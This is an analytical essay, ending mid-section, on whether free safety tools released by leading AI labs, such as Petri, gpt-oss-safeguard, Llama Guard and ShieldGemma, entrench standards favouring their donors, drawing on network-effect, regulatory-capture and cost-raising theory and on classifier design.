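# Whether safety tools given away by leading AI labs entrench standards that favour those labs

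## What the labs have given away and why it is disputed

Leading AI labs give away some of the software they write to test their models and catch harmful uses of them. One example is Petri, a set of automated tests for bad tendencies in language models, such as deceiving people or going along with harmful requests. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its new Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep the tool independent of any AI lab so that people across the industry would trust its results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already made Petri a major part of its checks on whether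 models would sabotage AI research.

The institute got a working set of tests without having to write one. It also now judges models partly with a method designed by one of the companies it tests. Both things matter, but people who write about free safety tools tend to stress one or the other. Some think the market leaders are sparing everyone else work they could not afford, while others think the leaders are deciding what everyone else will have to do to count as safe.

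### Classifiers, tests and written frameworks

A donated tool is any safety software, data or written framework that a company releases for free use, even if the company keeps control of it. Most are classifiers, evaluation software or frameworks.

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text going into or out of an AI system as allowed or harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a fairly unusual one, because the user supplies the rules. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A video game forum, for instance, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and sort its posts by that rule. The model is free to download, but developers have to pay for the computing power to run it. OpenAI admits that the model takes enough time and computing power to make screening a whole platform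 difficult, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

Evaluation software, such as Petri, tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Many small decisions are built into such software about what to ask the model and what counts as a bad answer, and someone has to make them before the first test runs.

Frameworks are documents, and people have to carry them out. In September 2025 Google gave data from its Secure AI Framework, a guide to protecting AI systems from attack, to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. According to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), the gift included a risk map, which sets out the security risks of AI systems and gives engineers a common vocabulary for them. (OASIS Open is the standards consortium that hosts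 the coalition.)

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. These policies mostly take an "if-then" form, in which a model that reaches a certain level of capability triggers a certain set of protections. Anyone can copy them, which makes them an obvious source for a start-up that needs a safety policy quickly. Copying the text is easy, but doing what it describes may take a team of specialists.

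Organisations other than the leading AI labs also offer free safety tools. Roblox, the games company, has released a model that detects abuse in audio clips. *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which grew out of a campaign in favour of open models and promises to build and share open safety tools. A small developer looking for free tools in 2026 therefore has options beyond the three or four largest labs.

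### Publishing, licensing and transferring control

People use the word "open" for several different arrangements. If a company only publishes its code, others can read it and look for mistakes, but the company keeps the copyright, and outsiders have no general right to build on the code.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy the model. The licence does not give outsiders a say in the next version, which OpenAI still designs. A user who dislikes the direction can copy the tool and develop the copy separately (programmers call this a fork). This gives users real protection, but less if customers and regulators want to see results from the original.

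In a transfer, the company also hands development to another body, the tool's steward, which maintains the tool and decides what changes go in. Meridian Labs is now Petri's steward. Anthropic compares the move to its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside data and software. The Coalition for Secure AI is now the steward of Google's risk map and will update and expand it. Google remains involved as one of the coalition's premier sponsors.

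Labels do not reliably show which arrangement applies. Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Meta described its Llama language models as "open-source" despite objections that they did not qualify, and that several news outlets repeated the term. The term matters legally because the European Union's AI Act exempts some systems released under free and open-source licences. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go further and call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification that policymakers inherited from ordinary software. For donated tools, it is usually more informative to ask who may change the tool and whose version other people will accept.

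### Incumbents and everyone else

The incumbents here are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that they already have the lawyers, security teams, technical staff and government contacts that a complex certification process would require. Start-ups and open-source developers would find such a process much harder.

"Smaller actors" is a looser group whose members want different things. Start-ups that train their own models compete directly with the incumbents, and a test that suits the incumbents' models could cost them sales. Firms that build products on somebody else's model need a decent classifier and some evidence to show their customers. A standard written around the incumbents' models may suit these firms well, since those are often the models they use.

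Another group, the developers of open-weight models, releases trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Some of these developers are large companies, such as Meta, but they cannot take back a model once they have released it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that this makes open-weight models harder to keep safe, because the developer can no longer cut off a user or update the safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Supporters of open models see this loss of control as the main benefit, since no single company can then decide who uses them.

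Small online platforms, such as forums and games with chat, will never train a frontier model. They want to find abusive posts without hiring a machine-learning team. Academic and public evaluators don't sell models, but their findings are only as good as their tools, and an evaluator that depends on a company's tool to test that company's products has to explain how its findings are independent. A single donated tool could easily help a forum, make no difference to an app developer and harm a start-up, so any claim that free tools are good or bad for "small players" has to specify which ones.

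### Standards, formal and otherwise

A standard is a shared way of doing something, specific enough that people can check whether someone has followed it. Formal standards come from recognised bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members draft, comment on and vote on the text. Following them is normally voluntary. Legal requirements come from legislatures or regulators and carry penalties, but a law can also refer to a standard.

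A de facto standard is a method that most parties follow although no authority requires it, and it usually spreads for practical reasons. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples through its own evaluation software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that after a three-month trial the group replaced this software with Inspect, a free evaluation program, partly to avoid solving problems that others had already solved. If enough evaluators make that choice, Inspect becomes the normal way to run a test, and anyone who does it differently has to explain why. Inspect came from the UK's AI Security Institute, not an AI company, so the example shows that a shared tool can become standard without any incumbent pushing it. The same mechanism would work just as well for a tool that an incumbent wrote.

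De facto standards can develop in AI because the law leaves so much open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. They generally require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy, but may not require much of its contents. Companies fill the gap with their own documents. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Courts and agencies that have to decide what counts as reasonable care also have little guidance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the customs available to them come mostly from developers of closed models. The article advocates releasing open models, but it does identify a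 way that industry customs could gain legal weight without anyone voting for them.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The maker, a customer or an independent auditor can do the checking, and both who does it and how they do it matter. A standard might require a model to be tested for deception before release, but an assessor would still need particular tests, a way of scoring them and a pass mark. A donated tool can supply all of these, so the company that donated it might have a lot of influence over what it takes to meet a standard even if it had none over the wording.

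Incumbents are helping to found new institutions for this work. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to write specifications that connect global standards with practical assessments. Its members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as industrial firms such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's own frameworks as helping to turn broad commitments into practices that others can check, and Appia's work as the next step.

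A more ambitious plan involves only the frontier labs. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays further details from the news site The Information. The three companies modelled the body on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support, and they went ahead without it.

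*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same story, reports that some people fear such a body would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who might have little part in writing its standards. Most of those developers would probably escape the first round of assessments but could come under the rules later. The body itself would write the criteria for which models to assess.

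### The case for sharing and the case against

Alexandra Reeve Givens, Kate Ruane and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, argue for sharing safety tools because they are expensive and slow to build and require expertise that many platforms lack, especially small, nonprofit and decentralised ones. They were welcoming the launch of ROOST, a nonprofit that builds and distributes free safety tools. Their organisation is a ROOST partner, so they are not neutral. The arrangement is at least reciprocal. ROOST's partners agree to use the tools and contribute code back, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*, and by the end of its first year ROOST had secured donations of source code from leading companies (ROOST, 2025).

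Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, makes a similar point about her company's donation. She says in the OASIS Open announcement that giving away the Secure AI Framework lets "organizations of all sizes" use the principles that protect Google's own systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia University, also argues that openness can produce safety methods suited to different communities and settings. People can adapt a tool to their needs if they are free to change it.

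The strongest version of the claim is that, without a donated tool, a small developer would often realistically have none. If so, the donor's motives hardly matter. When a platform becomes able to detect abuse, it and its users are better off whether Google acted out of public spirit or for publicity.

Yew and Judge offer the most developed critique, which starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Companies usually change laws by lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that releasing open models and developing evaluations can have a similar effect, by drawing regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They find that companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature to write into binding law. For example, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a proposed AI safety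 law in California, that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

Those two positions can both be right, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still be too unsettled to write into law. The evidence consists largely of what companies said and what legislators later did. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act has an exemption for it, but that doesn't show how much the request influenced the outcome.

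Yew and Judge worry mainly about weak regulation rather than harm to rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is the clearest source on the latter. It says that dominant technology firms often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. This is called standards capture, which means shaping a standard to serve some of the firms it governs at the expense of rivals or the public. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made a related charge about scrutiny of open-weight models.

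Together, these complaints make a stronger claim than any does alone. A company designs a safety tool around its own models and gives it away. Because the tool is free and competent, it spreads, and regulators and customers come to treat its results as the usual proof of safety. Rivals must then spend money adapting to a method that the company's own models already fit. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith and the tool works well. Yew and Judge say explicitly that they are not arguing that the technologies they discuss fail to protect people.

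Both claims can therefore be true of the same tool. Nobel and colleagues say that openness in AI generally brings in start-ups and researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench their power. Petri may save a university lab months of programming while making Anthropic's idea of a badly behaved model the one that everybody tests for. Entrenchment means a lasting advantage for incumbents that comes from the standard and not from safer products, so not every disadvantage to a rival counts. A Petri test works as it should if a start-up's model fails because it really does deceive people, but the critics have a point if the model is just as honest as Claude and fails because the test suits Claude better.

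## The argument that a free tool can entrench its donor

The case against donated tools needs several things to be true together, and it is easier to judge when each one stands separately. Take a set of tests like Petri. For Petri to leave Anthropic with a lasting advantage over rivals whose models are just as safe, five premises have to hold:

1. Adoption: many parties come to use the tool.
2. Embedding: it carries its donor's choices about what harm is and how to test for it.
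3. Persistence: leaving it is costly.
4. Recognition: regulators, buyers or insurers accept its use as evidence of safety.
5. Asymmetry: meeting the resulting standard costs rivals more, for reasons unrelated to safety.

If any one of these premises fails, so does the conclusion. Even a tool that everybody runs does not entrench its donor if no regulator or customer cares about it. But the premises support each other, since a popular tool is more likely to win recognition, and a recognised tool is harder to stop using. Most of the economics behind these premises predates the tools by decades.

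### Why people adopt a tool and stay with it

People adopt a free tool because it works and costs nothing. They may also adopt it because other people have, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the example of the telephone, which is worth more to its owner the more households have one. In their model a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y members. Buyers have to guess y before they choose. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that can make it dominate.

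A safety test has some network effects, because a score means more to a customer if other developers have published scores on the same test. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, adds that early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters' because later adopters take the early choices into account. The UK's AI Security Institute looks like a rather influential early adopter of Petri.

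Network effects are probably weak for classifiers, because a forum that screens its posts gains little when another forum installs the same classifier. They are probably stronger for tests whose results people want to compare, though an evaluator can run several sets of tests on one model. The argument's premise about adoption would be false if a survey of what developers and evaluators run found many tools in use and none with a large share. Download counts aren't enough to test the premise, since people download plenty of software they never use.

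It is hard to deny that tests in general embed their makers' priorities, since building one involves so many choices. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises the use of computing power as a yardstick for dangerous AI. Its argument that a measure makes some harms visible to regulators and pushes others to the margins also applies to safety tests. If a popular set of tests has forty scenarios about deception and none about bad medical advice, people may start to treat deception as most of what safety means.

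The natural reply is that users can change an open tool, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard even requires them to write the rules. This reply is fairly strong for classifiers. It is weaker for evaluations, because a developer who rewrites the tests can no longer compare its score with anyone else's, and that comparison was much of the reason to use the tool. Embedding would be refuted if a second team built its own tests for the same behaviour from scratch and those tests ranked the same models in the same order, because the donor's choices would then have made little difference to the result.

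Whether a tool stays entrenched depends on switching costs, which Klemperer says arise whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. Examples include moving a bank account and learning a new computer program. With an evaluation tool, the investment includes scripts and staff training, but old results may matter more. A company that has tested six models one way can't easily tell whether its seventh is safer unless it tests that one the same way.

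Sellers in ordinary markets exploit this by charging little at first to win customers and more once the customers are stuck. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a longer survey that Klemperer wrote with Joe Farrell, notes that the early contest for customers can sometimes make up for weak competition later. A free tool looks like an introductory price of zero, except that no higher price follows. OpenAI can't start charging for a version it has already released under the Apache licence. If lock-in benefits a donor, the benefit has to come from influence over what counts as safe.

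Apollo Research's move to Inspect is decent evidence that users can leave a tool, but Apollo left a private tool for a popular one, which network effects encourage anyway. It would be a better refutation of Persistence if a large evaluator left a popular tool for an obscure one, or for its own altered copy, and its customers and regulators didn't mind.

### How use of a tool becomes proof of safety

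Recognition involves the state. In the best-known theory of how firms use the state, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mostly works for their benefit. Governments can compel people and firms can't, so firms have good reason to want that power used in their favour.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits tended to be looser in states where many farmers owned trucks and where roads were good. They were also looser where the average rail journey was long, because trucks threatened the railways mainly on short trips. Protecting roads does not easily explain why Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000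 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

On this account, producers win such contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. People now call the result regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An admiring retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of the article, the first being that Stigler claimed too much.

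Stigler's work complicates the argument about free tools. He asked why an industry would rather have barriers to entry than cash from the government, and answered that it would have to share the cash with every newcomer. A free safety tool is also a subsidy that newcomers share. On Stigler's reasoning, a self-interested incumbent would have little reason to give one away unless it expected some other return, such as goodwill or a standard that later worked as a barrier.

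Stigler also thought that small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. A de facto standard may protect small developers less, because it can form without any public process in which they could ask for better terms.

AI law leaves room for Recognition to happen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into concrete duties, and gives industry a substantial role in shaping both. But the best objection comes from the same article, which finds that the standards and the code leave companies considerable discretion in how they comply. If companies can use any sound method, they don't need the donor's tool. One could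 test this by watching what happens when a developer uses a different but equally good test. If regulators, insurers and large customers accept the results with no extra questions or delay, Recognition is false.

### What policy experts said about capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI companies gain influence this way. It draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly people in US government, universities and think tanks, held in January and February 2024. The paper counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By that definition, a regulator that adopts a company's test because the test is good hasn't been captured, even if the company benefits.

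Agenda-setting was the channel of influence most often named as important, by experts in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes setting default standards and safety metrics. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which would spare them new spending while forcing competitors up to the same level. This suggestion is similar to the argument about donated tools.

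Still, the figure of 15 is easy to over-read, partly because agenda-setting also covered talk of an arms race with China and warnings that regulation would kill innovation. Wei and colleagues cite two interviews for the point about default standards and one for the point about metrics. The interviewer also showed people a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered, so some may have picked agenda-setting without having thought of it themselves. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

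On the main question, the interviews are, if anything, evidence against the critics. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy was already captured, and most worried about rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter much compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The think-tank executive said AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't made their products commercially successful, a reason that is much weaker now. The study is good evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, but it can't show that a default standard changed a law or harmed a rival.

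*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, uses news reports instead of interviews. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The list includes standard-setting by a dominant firm and standard-setting in a consortium, but neither was among the ten most frequent. This may reflect news coverage more than how often these mechanisms occur, since journalists seldom write about which test software an evaluator uses. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

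### Why the same standard can cost rivals more

Even a donor that gets every definition it wants could gain nothing if its rivals can meet the standard as cheaply as it does. The entrenchment argument therefore depends on an asymmetry, in which rivals pay more to comply. The theory comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), which looked for ways to hurt competitors that made more business sense than bankrupting them by selling at a loss. Raising competitors' costs is often cheaper, and it can be profitable even if they all stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

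Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Something raises everybody's costs, perhaps a new rule. The small firms cut back, the market price rises, and the dominant firm collects the higher price on everything it sells. It comes out ahead if

rise in price > rise in the dominant firm's own average cost,

with its output held fixed. Suppose a standard adds $1 per customer to the leader's costs and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $2.50. The leader is $1.50 per customer better off, even though the standard cost it money. If customers would sooner give up the product than pay more, the price might rise by only 50 cents, and the leader would lose from a standard that hurt its rivals far more.

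Safety testing doesn't fit this theory perfectly, because most of the expense comes once per model, not once per customer. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory focused on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost gives a small developer no direct reason to raise its price, but it can deter the developer from releasing a model at all. In AI, the damage would therefore probably appear as products that never launched, which are difficult to count.

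Harm to rivals also does not always mean harm to the public. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that prices and overall welfare could rise or fall, partly because business may move from a high-cost producer to a low-cost one. Liebeler, a critic of the theory, stressed that US courts had come to expect evidence of injury to competition, not only to particular competitors.

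For donated tools, the more basic objection is that incumbents have to meet the standard too, often for more models and under closer scrutiny. Small firms that build on an incumbent's model may even inherit its good results. Asymmetry could be tested, though the work would be tedious, by comparing what the donor and rivals of similar size spent to meet the standard on models that independent testers judge equally safe. If they spent about the same, the premise is false.

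### Popularity, sound rules and strategy

That comparison needs rivals of similar size because good rules can also burden small firms more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two American examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, an expense that big established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but many smaller banks left the business because of the costs. One can think both rules worthwhile and still regret that effect. The same is true of a costly safety test that catches dangerous models, so long as the cost comes from the checking itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sensibly argues that rules should favour companies with higher safety standards, not those with "more resources and better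 attorneys".

Popularity isn't entrenchment either, because entrenchment also requires the later premises. Katz and Shapiro (1994) observe in *Systems Competition and Network Effects* that popular products are more valuable in markets with network effects. If everyone uses Petri because everyone else does, they may all be better off, and Anthropic gets little more than a good reputation.

A standard can favour a firm that did not set out to benefit from it. Salop and Scheffman call the dominant firm a "predator", but the leader in the example above gains its $1.50 whether it planned the standard, opposed it or never noticed it. Capture does not require corruption either. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says that it often works through gaps in expertise and the power to set agendas. The R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, compares AI safety advocates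 to the Baptists in the old story of bootleggers and Baptists. The Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and the bootleggers, who wanted the same ban because it was good for business, profited however sincere the Baptists were. A safety team can likewise write the best test it can, designed around the models it knows best, and unintentionally give its employer an advantage.

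One way to isolate the donor's effect on rivals is to imagine that a university had released the same tool. Rivals would still face any disadvantage that comes from having a standard, so only the disadvantage that would disappear can be attributed to the donor.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a start-up needs twelve weeks of engineering work to produce results that customers will accept. The big company that donated the tool needs two, because its own staff wrote it and know what the next version will change. The gap is ten weeks. If a university released the same code instead, the company would have to learn it like anyone else and would need five weeks. The start-up would still need twelve, so the gap would fall to seven. Three of the original ten weeks therefore came from the company being the donor, and a neutral steward could, in principle, remove them.

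The other seven weeks of the gap remain partly because identical code would fit the big company's models just as well as before. Suppose the university instead writes its own tool for the same job, without any particular company's models in mind, and the start-up now needs nine weeks and the big company six. The gap shrinks by another four weeks, which came from the original design and which changing the steward alone wouldn't have removed. The last three weeks, which are what Peltzman was describing, would exist under any standard because the bigger company has more engineers and more practice. Only the seven weeks removed by the two changes count as entrenchment by the donor.

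One weakness of the experiment is that the university's tool might never have caught on. Klemperer says markets with network effects tend to favour technologies whose owners have reason to promote them, rather than open technologies that nobody sponsors. Without a sponsor there might be no standard, which would remove the start-up's disadvantage but also any benefit from the tool. Somebody has to fund the tool, but that can be a public body, as with Inspect.

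### The case that shared tools do the opposite

If no shared tool existed, each firm would write its own tests, which only rich firms can do well. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would get two safety reports based on different tests, be unable to compare them, and buy from the company it had heard of. In this scenario, donated tools would make the incumbents less entrenched, the opposite of what the critics claim.

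Economic theory supports this argument about as much as the opposing one. Klemperer warns that adopters may fail to coordinate and "splinter" among different networks, that buyers' expectations favour established firms, and that agreeing on a standard by committee can be painfully slow. A free tool that already works lets adopters avoid the committee process. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* also lists standard-setting among the kinds of regulation that can expand a market.

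In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, when all products are compatible, every buyer belongs to one network. The only possible outcome is then that every firm sells the same amount, whatever its reputation. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with good reputations or large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, so a market leader that gives away a common test seems to be acting against that tendency.

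There are two problems with relying on this result. First, a shared test makes safety reports comparable without making the models interchangeable, so the donor gives up less than the firms in the paper would. Second, Katz and Shapiro assume that all firms have the same production costs. They allow the one-off cost of becoming compatible to differ between firms, but this cost doesn't affect sales as long as every firm can cover it and stay in business, and the asymmetry argument is that some firms can't.

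The hypothesis would be wrong if small developers ran the shared tests, published good results and still lost cautious customers to well-known companies, or if buyers never looked at the scores. It would also be doubtful if small developers did just as well in areas of AI without a shared test.

Both hypotheses could be true of the same tool at different times. While the tool is optional, a small developer can use whatever saves it work and ignore the rest. Once customers or regulators expect the tool's results, the developer has to produce them even if it had a cheaper way of showing that its model was safe. Researchers could test for this by comparing what an equally safe rival spends on demonstrating safety before and after that change, and measuring the donor's own spending over the same period.

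## Safety classifiers and whose definition of harm they carry

Classifiers are a good test of the Embedding premise because their makers usually publish the list of harms each one looks for. Anyone can compare Meta's list with Google's. But a list doesn't show how a classifier will apply it, which depends on how these models work.

### From a message to a verdict

Llama Guard, Meta's free classifier, is a language model. A developer gives it a message inside a template that lists categories of harm, such as violent crimes or hate. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories the message falls under. If someone asks how to make a bomb, Llama Guard 4 outputs "unsafe" and "S9", its code for indiscriminate weapons.

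There is a number behind that word. A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, and Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the first word can serve as a score for how unsafe the message is. Google's classifier, ShieldGemma, answers Yes or No to the question of whether a message breaks a rule. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on the model, gives a formula for the score that, with the settings Google used in its tests, comes down to

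score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The developer picks a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and blocks everything that scores above it.

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, its classifier flags 70 of the harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 70/100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 45/900, or 5%. If the forum lowers the threshold to 0.3, the classifier might catch 90 harmful messages and flag 180 harmless ones. Recall rises to 90%, but the false positive rate rises to 20%, and two-thirds of the messages moderators have to read are harmless.

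Which setting is better depends on the product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* suggests that social platforms and creative tools should worry more about blocking innocent users, and that clinical and child-safety tools should worry more about missing something. (It produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the classifiers in it, though it says it did the analysis independently.)

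Both rates also assume that somebody has already decided which 100 messages were harmful.

### Fixed categories and policies that the user writes

In the older design, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from the labels. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples have in common.

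ShieldGemma shows how much of a classifier's definition of harm can come from one company. Google wrote definitions for six types of harm, including harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. Its Gemini model generated most of the example messages, and three raters judged each one against Google's definitions, with the majority deciding. Google trained ShieldGemma on about 10,500 examples. A developer who downloads it gets the result of all those judgments and can't easily remove any one of them.

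*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes Llama Guard's categories as fixed because users can switch a category off but must retrain the model to change the list's structure. This slightly overstates the limit, since Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says developers can use the first Llama Guard's template to create their own categories. Google's ShieldGemma also receives its definitions in the prompt. When Google tested it with OpenAI's definitions on messages OpenAI had labelled, the middle-sized version got an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.79 for OpenAI's own moderation service. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that are flagged.) These classifiers can therefore apply definitions other than their developers' own, though they are still likely to do best on the harms they trained on.

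OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the other approach, in which the only list of harms is the policy the user writes. A forum that doesn't mind swearing, for example, can leave it out of its policy. This removes the most visible part of Embedding.

But the classifier still has to interpret the policy's wording. If a gaming forum bans threats, for example, the classifier must decide whether "you're dead next round" counts as one. OpenAI first built this kind of classifier for its own use, called Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The released models are an open version of that approach. If those experts read "threat" broadly, the classifier probably does too, whatever the forum meant by the word.

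The forum can fix this mistake by adding a line about game talk. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model also provides reasoning that the forum can read to find out what went wrong. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that this reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy the user supplied, and a developer will only correct the misreadings it notices.

One could test how much of OpenAI's outlook remains in the model by giving it policies that contradict OpenAI's and counting how often it follows them. OpenAI's published results on public datasets can't show this, because OpenAI ran those tests with its own internal policies or a prompt adapted from them. ROOST found the model good at understanding different policies, but ROOST had helped OpenAI prepare the release.

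Researchers have begun to build the right sort of test, which checks whether a classifier's verdict changes with the policy it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers on the same picture under two policies that call for opposite verdicts. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, where the same action can be fine under one policy and violate another. Its 4-billion-parameter classifier was right 89% of the time on the paper's own test and 72% on a different one, DynaBench, so applying other people's rules seems to be noticeably harder, even for a model built to do it.

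Feng and colleagues work at two Chinese universities. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes another classifier of this kind, built at Johns Hopkins University. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5% accuracy across tests of policy-following. Since groups other than OpenAI can build these classifiers, a developer who distrusts OpenAI's reading of a policy can try someone else's.

### Whether OpenAI kept the better tool

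By OpenAI's own figures, the classifiers it gave away were weaker than Safety Reasoner, the one it used itself. In October 2025 it tested all three on judging messages under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger, 120-billion-parameter released model scored 46.3%, and the smaller one scored 43.6%.

These scores look terrible partly because a model got credit for a message only if it was right under every policy. If each message came with five policies (an invented number) and a model had an independent 86% chance of being right on each, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. On the same assumptions, the gap between 46.3% and 52.2% would mean a difference in accuracy of about two percentage points per policy.

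The gap nearly disappears on the two public datasets in the same report. On the messages that OpenAI labelled in 2022, the released models scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner 82.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9% against Safety Reasoner's 81.3%. The tool OpenAI kept was not much better than the released models, which beat GPT-5 in its reasoning mode on the multi-policy test.

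The parts of the system that OpenAI kept may matter more. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. A start-up that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets one part of this system and has to find the rest itself if a customer asks for protection "like OpenAI's". This is evidence about only one donor, and a company could have decent reasons to hold back a version that is too big for most people to run.

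### Who wrote the shared list of harms

Llama Guard's categories come from both Meta and MLCommons, a nonprofit best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software. MLCommons also runs a chatbot safety test called AILuminate, which sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades it from Poor to Excellent by how often it gives an unacceptable answer.

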